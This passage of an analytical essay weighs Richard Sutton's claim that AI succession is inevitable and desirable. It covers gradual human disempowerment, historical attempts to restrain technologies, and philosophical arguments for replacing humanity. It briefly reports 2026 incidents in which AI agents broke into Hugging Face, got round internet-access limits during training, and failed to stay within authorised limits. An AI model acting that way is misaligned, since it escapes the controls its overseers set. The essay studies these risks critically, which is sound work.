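People have also exterminated animals on purpose. In 1281 Edward I of England commissioned Peter Corbet to destroy all the wolves in several western counties, and within a few centuries England had no wolves.

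Neanderthals are a more doubtful case. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe, but researchers disagree about why, and about whether modern humans were more intelligent. The two groups interbred, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa have roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA. Sutton wondered in the interview whether today's humans might be like Neanderthals who "give rise to Homo sapiens", but Neanderthals were mostly our cousins rather than our ancestors.

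If Agüera y Arcas meant groups of humans, he has a better case. Some peoples have slaughtered others with better weapons, greater numbers or better organisation, but nobody has shown that they were more intelligent.

Premise four doesn't require extermination. Gorillas still exist, but their survival depends largely on what humans do. According to Rifat, Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and said he wanted to develop approaches that avoid dominance. That aim is hard to reconcile with premise four, unless the most intelligent beings can gain most of the power without dominating anyone.

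### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues dread Sutton's conclusion but provide the strongest support for it. They argue that humans could permanently lose their influence even if no AI seizes power or wants to. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people tolerably well, they note, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. A second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it: these systems depend on people's work, so they tend to keep people fed, educated and fairly content.

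In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. A teacher can buy a coffee because a school needs her work and a café needs her money. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, a company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't. Firms would stop paying most people, and businesses would have less reason to produce what those people want.

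Governments also need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets its money from something like oil. Such a state needs less from its taxpayers and can often ignore them. A government with automated police and soldiers would have even less to fear from its citizens.

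The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI could remove that limit. In early 2023, a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. People posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered later models' training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that other companies' models could adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it was an early example of a character that spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

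One of these systems can usually help correct another. For instance, a government can tax companies and support people who lose their jobs. But if AI does the work, the government will no longer depend on the people who need its support.

People might not notice the loss at first. They may grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get what they need, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Duvenaud described a few dozen people living in luxury on an acre of land, which others might come to see as a "criminally decadent" use of space and power that could support millions of digital minds.

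Sutton's historical examples are English aristocrats and kings. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings became figureheads, but not always peacefully. Parliament executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688. Neither example shows power moving to more intelligent beings. Aristocrats lost power to factory owners because factories became a better source of wealth than land.

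Gradual disempowerment therefore supports Sutton's conclusion but not quite his reasons. It doesn't require superintelligence, since a fairly ordinary AI could replace a worker if it were cheap enough. It also doesn't require AIs to gain the power that humans lose. That power could pass to companies and governments that nobody really controls, rather than to the most intelligent beings.

Jedlička's main objection is that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People who lose their jobs and political influence will probably organise and fight back. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against it. Duvenaud thinks voters will keep electing politicians who promise to protect jobs, but that these politicians won't be able to slow automation without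 their country falling behind others. He adds that a government facing millions of unemployed protesters might restrict their freedom to protest. These replies are plausible but uncertain, because politics is hard to predict.

Other critics doubt that the process would get very far. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, such scenarios are perhaps ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If AIs do what their owners want, it isn't obvious why the owners would let themselves lose power.

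Even people who take gradual disempowerment very seriously don't call it certain. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humans value by 2100, from all causes, at 70–80%, but he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" to rule out people living indefinitely on a small share of the machine economy's wealth. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, but they think people can still intervene.

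### What people hand over

An AI starts with what its makers give it, such as computers, electricity and internet access. It might then take more by theft or deceit. On the gradual account, people instead keep giving it more, which *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls a "vicious cycle". Whether people could stop depends largely on how much the AI still needs them.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, puts this into a simple mathematical model. Humans divide a fixed stock of resources with an AI that doesn't care about them at all. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without humans. If the AI would lose only their help by refusing to bargain, it will never give them more than 1 − θ of the resources, because their help isn't worth more than that.

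Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. In the model, humans then need only a tenth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If a tenth is also enough to sustain the help they give, a bargain can benefit both sides only when θ is below 0.9, meaning the AI would lose more than a tenth of its output without humans. If resources became a hundred times as productive, humans would need only a hundredth, and the limit on θ would rise to 0.99, provided that a hundredth was also enough to sustain their help. If sustaining it still took a tenth, the limit would stay at 0.9. At θ = 1, the AI has no reason to give humans anything, however rich the world has become.

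This condition doesn't include the AI's capability. In the model, an AI has a reason to share with people only if it needs them, however capable it is. Premise four therefore also assumes that more intelligent AIs will be more independent. Mohseni makes the same assumption and doesn't claim to prove it. It is reasonable if AIs learn to run the mines, chip factories and power stations they rely on, but this would take robots and a lot of construction as well as intelligence.

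People could also keep some leverage if they were able to impose losses on an AI that refused to share. Once the AI needed nothing from them, they could get the tenth of the resources in the example only by credibly threatening it with the loss of more than a tenth of its potential output. The threat of a fixed loss would therefore become less effective as the AI became more productive.

Even an AI that needs humans may not have to give them much in return. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group that controls the only source of advanced chips could do much better, though it might keep the gains to itself. The lack of a common authority, which is premise one of Sutton's argument, therefore makes it harder for people to bargain together with the AI that research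 produces, as well as to stop the research.

Horses had no such bargaining power. People replaced horses and mules with tractors and motor vehicles without having to defeat them, and the number of these animals in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Humans are in a better position because they can see the replacement coming and still own the machines that would replace them.

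Handing something over doesn't always mean losing it. An airline passenger gives the pilot complete control of the plane but can choose another airline next time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems. For example, an elected council could let an AI run the buses as long as the council could still change the routes or bring back human planners.

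That last option may disappear if nobody trains planners any more. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon have, which would make the AI harder to replace. The council could prevent this by paying a few people to keep planning routes, although someone would question the expense every year.

Competition makes it harder to keep such safeguards. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs that work alone. If the assistants subtly change what their users do, these teams could outcompete other people and produce work that fits human values less well. A publisher might refuse to use AI because it dislikes such work. But if its rivals could sell books at half the price, it might go out of business unless enough of them refused too.

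## Whether societies can hold back a technology

A publisher that dislikes AI-written books could keep refusing to publish them if a law or an agreement bound its rivals too. Sutton's first premise is that no authority binds everyone, and his prediction depends on that staying true until the successors arrive. Some past attempts to hold back a technology succeeded for a long time.

### The case that nobody can

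In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physics and economic incentives have largely settled which technologies humanity will develop, and in what order. They think a ban can delay a technology but can't prevent it. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This gives them an interest in the conclusion, but it doesn't refute their evidence.

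Part of the argument that technologies are hard to hold back is that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They also point to the Aztecs, whose ancestors had been cut off from Europe for over 10,000 years, but who had irrigated fields, a street grid, money and tax officials when the Spanish arrived.

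This is good evidence that one inventor's refusal makes little difference. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, it would have become cheap anyway. It is much weaker evidence about prohibitions, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. A list of things invented twice also can't include anything that people decided not to invent. And societies that share an invention may use it differently. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but nobody there seems to have built carts, probably because there were no animals to pull them.

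The argument from competition is stronger. Barnett and colleagues anticipate the counterexamples of nuclear power and human cloning, which many countries have restricted or banned. They reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job, and that cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage. They say the proper test is a technology with a large, quick advantage and no substitute. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which several countries built. They add that smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and that American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

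Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have partly succeeded. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s. Nine have them now, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. But limiting a technology to nine owners would not be enough to prevent succession if a single builder could bring it about.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, offers a more careful version, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if scientific and technological work doesn't "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions may change the order in which technologies are developed, he argues, but better instruments and wider knowledge will eventually make even a neglected technology possible to develop with a tiny effort.

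Bostrom lists two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop one they could have developed. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second, so using the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail would be circular. Bostrom also points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it. If humanity learned how to build its successors but never did, Sutton's prediction would still be false.

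The condition about research ceasing matters because a ban on AI alone would let the rest of science continue. Computers would keep improving and neuroscientists would keep learning how brains work, so AI would become easier to build every year the ban lasted.

### When competition decides

Allan Dafoe, whose general argument Kulveit and colleagues borrowed, tried in 2015 to specify when technology behaves as if nobody controlled it. He thought that technological determinists and their critics could both be right, depending on the scale. A single factory or town may have plenty of freedom in how it uses a machine. But over centuries, and among many rival states, choices that weaken the people who make them tend to disappear, because those people lose or copy the winners. The overall path therefore looks fixed, even though people decide every step.

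On this account, the fiercer the competition a society faces, the harder it is for that society to hold back a technology. In Japan, for example, armies used guns in very large numbers by the late sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns, who had unified the country, then restricted gunmaking to a few places, and Japanese gunsmiths hardly improved their weapons for more than two centuries. The shoguns could do this because they had no serious rival at home and few enemies abroad. American steam warships arrived in 1853. Fifteen years later the shogunate had fallen, and Japan's new rulers were arming the country with modern weapons as fast as they could.

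Whether societies can hold back a technology is largely a matter of politics rather than a law of technology. Companies and countries now compete fiercely over AI. Whether they will still compete in the same way in 2040 or 2060 depends on treaties and governments, and can't be predicted from the history of aluminium.

### Cases of restraint

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. Her list of valuable technologies that people slowed down for safety or ethical reasons includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. A technology can also stall without anyone objecting to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until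 1939.

Most of her examples are delays, and a few were probably mistakes, but they show that money and obvious usefulness don't determine when a technology arrives. Four cases from biology come closer to what a halt to AI would require.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from tumour-causing viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. American funders issued formal guidelines the following year, and by 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria. The pause worked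 because few laboratories could do the experiments and most of them depended on public grants. It also lasted only seven months, and everybody expected to resume the research.

The Biological Weapons Convention has forbidden its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons since 1975. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and signed it, but then violated it for about 17 years. It secretly expanded its weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. The treaty provides for no routine inspections, and talks about adding them collapsed in 2001. Most members still seem to have complied,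 partly because germs are poor weapons that act slowly and may infect the side that uses them.

Societies have held back the editing of human embryos mostly through national laws and disapproval. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue the genetic modification of people, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. By the end of 2025 nobody had confirmed any births from edited embryos beyond the three that resulted from He's work. The restraint may be weakening, since several American start-ups began work on embryo editing that year. Countries have also given up fairly little by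 holding back, because parents can avoid most serious inherited diseases by screening embryos, and a country that edited its children for intelligence would wait twenty years for the benefit.

Mirror life is the newest case. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would use the other. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and asked that nobody make one. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. The scientists thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet been able to defy the request. That also made it a good time to ask, since no company was selling mirror bacteria and chemists can make useful mirror molecules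 without a living cell.

### How AI differs

AI is easier to control than some technologies mainly because it is expensive to develop. Editing an embryo takes a small laboratory, whereas training a leading AI model takes a huge number of specialised chips. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sees significant leverage in the chips' very specific supply chain. A government that controlled the chips could prevent a large training run without having to persuade researchers not to attempt it.

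This advantage would shrink with time. Suppose the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every two years. A model that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a million in 20 years, and inspectors who once had to watch a few companies would have to watch thousands of universities and businesses. Sutton's research plans make the problem worse. If the core of a mind fits into about five pages of code, a ban would have to stop people from copying those pages once somebody had written them.

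A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is easy to find, but nobody outside can tell whether it is training a forbidden AI model or answering customers' questions. The Soviet biological weapons programme exploited the same ambiguity, since much of the equipment for growing anthrax can also grow vaccines. Inspectors would need to get inside AI data centres and know what the chips were doing.

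The biggest difference is the financial reward. Nobody was getting rich from mirror bacteria, but an AI company can sell each improved model within months and use the money to build the next. Barnett and colleagues are right that AI fits their test much better than cloning does.

Grace argues convincingly that people need no treaty to stop them from building an AI that would probably destroy them, because it would have no value to them. She compares it to other useless machines that engineers could make but don't. But this restrains only people who believe in the danger. A builder who shares Sutton's cheerful view of succession would consider the same system worth building.

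### Waiting if the others wait

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed. Carlsmith thinks the incentives to rush may be weaker than that. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

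To see what follows, suppose country A gives extinction a value of 0, a surviving world that it leads 1, one that its rival leads 0.5, and one that neither leads 0.75. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to get there first. The average outcomes for A are then:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| A rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A should rush if its rival rushes and wait if its rival waits, even without a treaty. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. With these numbers, A should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to wait.

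The result depends heavily on what A believes and wants. If A thinks a world led by its rival would be worthless and a shared one worth only 0.5, waiting together scores 0.45, and A does better to rush in every case. The same is true if A doesn't believe in the extinction risk. Carlsmith acknowledges this dependence, which is probably the largest obstacle to restraint because governments and companies disagree so widely about the danger.

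In a stag hunt, predictions can also affect the result. If enough people tell A that its rival will never wait, A's estimate may drop below 46% and A will rush, which gives the rival a reason to rush too. Announcing that succession is inevitable may therefore help bring it about. O'Sullivan makes a similar complaint in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, where he calls the inevitability of superintelligence "manufactured". In passages that appear in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he says that investors invest because advanced AI seems near, and that governments put off regulation because they don't want to handicap their own companies.

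That goes further than his evidence. Chips and algorithms have improved a great deal, whatever motives people have for saying so. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* more carefully separates why such stories spread from whether they are true. It explains why a story of destiny would appeal to people who are uneasy about what they are building, and separately calls ideologies that welcome succession "both false and dangerous".

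### Pauses and promises in 2026

AI companies held back in 2026, mostly after something went wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

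A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent in training had got round the limits on its internet access, and that OpenAI was stopping all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident of its additional safeguards. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

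These costly decisions show that a leading company can stop when it wants to. But it can pause alone only for as long as it can tolerate falling behind. Anthropic revised its policy in February to reflect this. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The pressure Dafoe described affects even a company that takes the risks unusually seriously.

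Some of the people under that pressure have asked for a way to ease it. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). Coordinating the pace is much harder, because everyone has to take part. Within days Mark Zuckerberg had implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that Meta had held back a model of its own.

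Governments also acted, though modestly. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he had also said the country wouldn't be "putting on brakes". On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (Gizmodo, 2026).

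Berg's letter listed the experiments that nobody should do, and the Biological Weapons Convention specifies what its members may not make. Neither the accord nor the dialogue, as reported, identifies an AI system that nobody may build, so Sutton's first premise is true for now. Carlsmith expects rules within a single country to be easier than global ones, since a national government can already impose them on every company there. No equivalent body exists for the whole world, and he isn't sure one would be desirable, because whoever ran it would have enormous power. Sutton would agree with that. But his premise has to hold for decades, and the two governments that matter most have at least agreed to talk.

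### Delay and prevention

Sutton's argument requires only that succession happen "eventually", so no delay can refute him. If the chance is 5% a year, succession becomes more likely than not within 14 years. If restraint cuts the chance to 1%, this takes 69 years. To prevent succession permanently, people would have to keep lowering the yearly chance while cheaper computers and better science raised it.

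The historical cases don't show that anyone can hold back a technology permanently. Of the four restraints from biology, the convention on biological weapons has lasted the longest, at only 51 years. The Tokugawa restrictions lasted much longer but ended soon after people who had never accepted them arrived with better guns. Sutton has the stronger argument here, though half a century of modern examples is weak evidence for a claim about all future time.

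Even Barnett and colleagues agree that people can at least delay a technology. They object to delaying full automation because they think automation would bring medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people. That argument for speed makes sense only if people can choose how fast to automate.

Grace thinks it is a mistake to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. Fifty more years would let most of today's adults live out their lives in a world that humans still run. It would also give researchers time to work on alignment, which is why Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. Delay could matter even if Bostrom's conjecture is right and people are bound to obtain a capability eventually, because its effects on them can depend on which other technologies and laws they already have. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply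 to Barnett and colleagues, argues that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up some relative to others.

*On Inevitability* (2026), which rejects the belief that superintelligence is bound to come, traces the idea that machines are improving faster than people back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. Butler thought machines would eventually rule the world and called for their immediate destruction. His prediction may still come true, but even if machines take over in 2040, a reader who gave up on the human future in 1863 would have done so 177 years too early.

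## Whether succession would be good

Butler and Sutton make much the same prediction, but Butler wanted people to destroy the machines before they took over, while Sutton wants people to be proud of them. The prediction therefore can't settle which attitude is right. Sutton gave Patel several reasons to think well of succession in a few minutes. He called it a success for science and a great step for the universe, suggested that people could regard AIs as their offspring, and said that the present state of things is pretty bad anyway. Other people have worked out some of these reasons more carefully.

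### Newer and better

The argument from cosmic history is short:

1. The universe is entering a great new stage, in which intelligent beings are designed.
2. Humans are bringing that stage about.
3. So humans should be proud of it and welcome it.

Even if Sutton has counted the stages correctly, his conclusion also requires later stages to be better than earlier ones. That is implausible as a general rule, because some later stages look worse. In about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and probably swallow the Earth. Long after that, on the usual forecast, the last stars will burn out and leave the universe cold and dark.

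Sutton also can't show that succession would be good just by saying that more capable beings are better, since he defines intelligence as part of the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. More ability would make a poisoner more dangerous, for example. More intelligence makes the universe better only if the intelligent beings want decent things or their lives are good for them, and we can't establish either from a timeline.

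Google co-founder Larry Page seems to have made the same leap. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, repeats a story from Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. In the story, Page calls digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and wants to let the best minds win. But something can be natural without being desirable, as smallpox was. And if "best" just means "whichever minds win", the best minds will win by definition, which doesn't make the outcome good.

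Sutton's better reply to Patel was that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that finding out what intelligence is would be a great success for science and the humanities. That is a good reason to be proud of the discovery, but not of succession. The physicists who explained nuclear fission in 1939 could be proud of their explanation without being glad about everything people later did with it. Likewise, people could learn how intelligence works and then build only tools.

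### Counting everybody's good

Sutton calls his first reasons "human-centric" and asks people to take "the point of view of the universe" instead. The English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick made this phrase famous in philosophy. He wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that from this point of view one individual's good matters no more than another's, unless there is reason to think that more good can come about in one case than in the other. He qualified the phrase with "if I may say so", presumably because the universe doesn't literally have a point of view.

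Sutton takes the universe's point of view to judge which events are major, and from there humanity looks like a step on the way to something else, whereas Sidgwick took it to decide how much each individual's good should count. In Sidgwick's version, the eight billion humans matter no less, because each of them counts as much as any AI with an equal amount at stake.

Sidgwick's exception still allows an argument for succession. If artificial beings could have much better lives than humans with the same resources, an impartial judge might prefer a future that includes those beings.

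### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller developed this thought in 2017 into the most careful academic argument for replacement. His reasoning, which Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, calls simple and speculative, goes roughly like this:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
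2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and ageing.
3. Such beings could therefore have much better lives than humans do, and use resources more efficiently.
4. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
5. So once such beings are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to them.

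Shiller takes the first two premises for granted and defends the fourth, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from a puzzle about climate change. Continuing to burn fuel changes who meets whom and when couples have children, so most of the people who later suffer from the heat would never have been born otherwise. They can't complain that burning fuel made them worse off, but most people still think it is wrong to cause that suffering for a small gain.

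A moral theory must then compare whole future populations, as well as consider what happens to particular people. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to bring about the worse-off of two populations for a small benefit, there must also be a reason to bring about the better-off one at a small sacrifice. He can't find a principled way to accept the first claim and deny the second.

He rules out human extinction by force or suicide, and suggests instead that each generation could be much smaller than the last. If every generation were half the size of the one before, it would take about 33 generations, or nearly a thousand years, to go from eight billion people to one. At South Korea's 2024 birth rate of about 0.75 children per woman, it would take less time.

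Two of the usual reasons for dreading extinction don't apply to Shiller's version. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes the view that extinction would be bad mainly because it would kill everybody alive at the time, but nobody is killed in Shiller's version. Other people dread extinction because it would leave the future empty, and his future is full of happy beings.

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfections give life depth. He replies that designers could include the useful ones, and that humans would have to be very lucky to have exactly the right amount of misery already. The second is that it would be better to improve humans. He replies that building new beings from scratch is probably easier than repairing bodies that were not designed for repair. The third is that humanity contributes to diversity. He replies that artificial beings could vary far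 more than humans do, and that a few small human communities could remain if necessary.

That last concession considerably weakens the case for extinction. If some humans may stay, the question is how many, and the argument is now about sharing resources. Shiller wants humans to go because the Earth's resources are finite, but the Earth catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. Artificial beings that could live in space could use nearly all the rest without taking any land from humans, so his argument from scarcity works only while both have to live on the same planet.

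Shiller's argument also depends on replacement having a "comparatively low cost", but for many people, having no children or grandchildren would be one of the greatest losses imaginable. Shiller accepts that people may have a right to choose what kind of children to have, and he calls replacement the "good and decent" thing for the species to do without claiming that it is a duty. He thinks the last humans needn't be lonely because they would have their artificial progeny for company, but this would comfort only people who already thought of the AIs as their progeny.

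A deeper worry is that Shiller treats lives as containers for well-being, so that a life with more of it can replace a life with less. Philosophers debate the same issue in animal ethics. *Animal Business* considers whether a farmer could kill a happy animal and breed an equally happy one to replace it, and cites Richard Yetter Chappell's example of a person who has enough anti-venom for only one of two poisoned people. She finds the choice horrible because each of them matters to her separately, and saving one doesn't cancel the loss of the other. The example is a strong objection to killing people to make room for happier AIs, but a weaker one to Shiller's plan, because humans who are never born don't lose anything.

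Shiller admits that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. He thinks they could deny that artificial minds are possible or that anyone could recognise them, argue that something about humans is irreplaceable, or hold that people owe little to future generations. He finds doubt about artificial minds very reasonable, but suspects that attachment to humanity is a bias like racism.

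### Whether it is a prejudice to prefer humans

Page made the same accusation against Elon Musk, according to Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk said Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future, and that OpenAI existed because of this remark (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

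Musk was suing a competitor when he said this, so his version needs some caution, but Tegmark's story suggests that Page did hold views of this kind. The date is uncertain. Musk told the court that the meeting took place in 2015, while Slashdot's extract dates the conversation in Tegmark's book to 2017, the year the book came out. If the quarrel led to the founding of OpenAI, it can't have happened later than 2015. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts a similar argument in 2013, and Musk and Page may well have had it more than once.

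People who use the word "speciesism" mean that "because she's human" is no better a reason than "because he's white". The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published posthumously in 2006.

Williams first denies that there is any cosmic point of view. He says people who conclude from the size of the universe that human life doesn't matter have confused failing a test of cosmic importance with there being no such test. In his view, humans matter to humans, and people can act on this without claiming that humans matter more to the universe, because nothing matters to the universe. If he is right, people who step aside from being human, as Sutton asks, give up the standpoint they were judging from without getting a clearer view of what is valuable.

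In *The point of view of the universe*, an essay on Sidgwick, Williams raises the related difficulty that impartiality of this kind requires people to keep their theory of what is right apart from the dispositions that make them who they are. A mother who loved her son only because an impartial calculation recommended it would not love him in the usual sense.

None of this weakens Shiller's argument much, because he doesn't mention the universe's point of view. He needs only the claim that well-being is good whoever has it. Utilitarians sometimes defend that claim by imagining an Ideal Observer, who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about it equally. Williams thinks that taking in all that suffering for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that somebody guided by it would want to annihilate the planet. He concludes that sympathy makes sense only as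 part of a human life, where people can extend it to animals.

This isn't quite an answer, because a person could count everyone's suffering equally without feeling all of it, just as an accountant can add up debts without feeling the pain of each one.

Williams is more convincing on racism. Racists and sexists who were challenged usually had to add further reasons, such as false claims about the intelligence of black people or women. But people who hear that someone is trapped in a burning building need no reason to send help beyond knowing that it's a human being. Williams thinks they act out of loyalty to their species, and that this is an ordinary ethical idea, like loyalty to a people or a culture.

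Williams tests it by imagining benevolent aliens who are very good at running peaceful societies. They propose to rid humans, painlessly, of their prejudices and some of their culture. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. He then supposes that the aliens decide this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who have agreed to judge everything by principles they share with the aliens may find that they can't object, because by those principles their objection may be just another prejudice. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

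A member of a lynch mob could ask this question too, which is the obvious problem with it. Williams knew that appeals to group loyalty often come with lies and violence, and he thought critics of speciesism were often right about how people treat animals. A father may buy shoes for his own daughter first, but he may not take another child's. Similarly, by Williams's argument, people may care especially about humans, but they may not ignore an AI that can suffer.

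Williams's question is easier to answer in the case of AIs, because they will exist only if people build them, whereas the aliens in his story arrive uninvited.

### If the successors feel nothing

Shiller's first premise includes AI consciousness, and his argument fails without it. If the AIs have no experiences, their lives can't go well for them, and humanity would have stepped aside for the empty world that Bostrom feared.

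Shiller argues briefly that conscious machines are possible. Engineers could in principle replace each neuron with an artificial part that does the same job, and the result would behave just as a person does. Beings that behave alike, through similar processes, probably have similar experiences. This argument is fair for a faithful copy of a brain but much weaker for today's systems, which produce similar behaviour through different processes. A language model also learns from text in which people often describe their feelings, so it would talk about feelings whether or not it had any.

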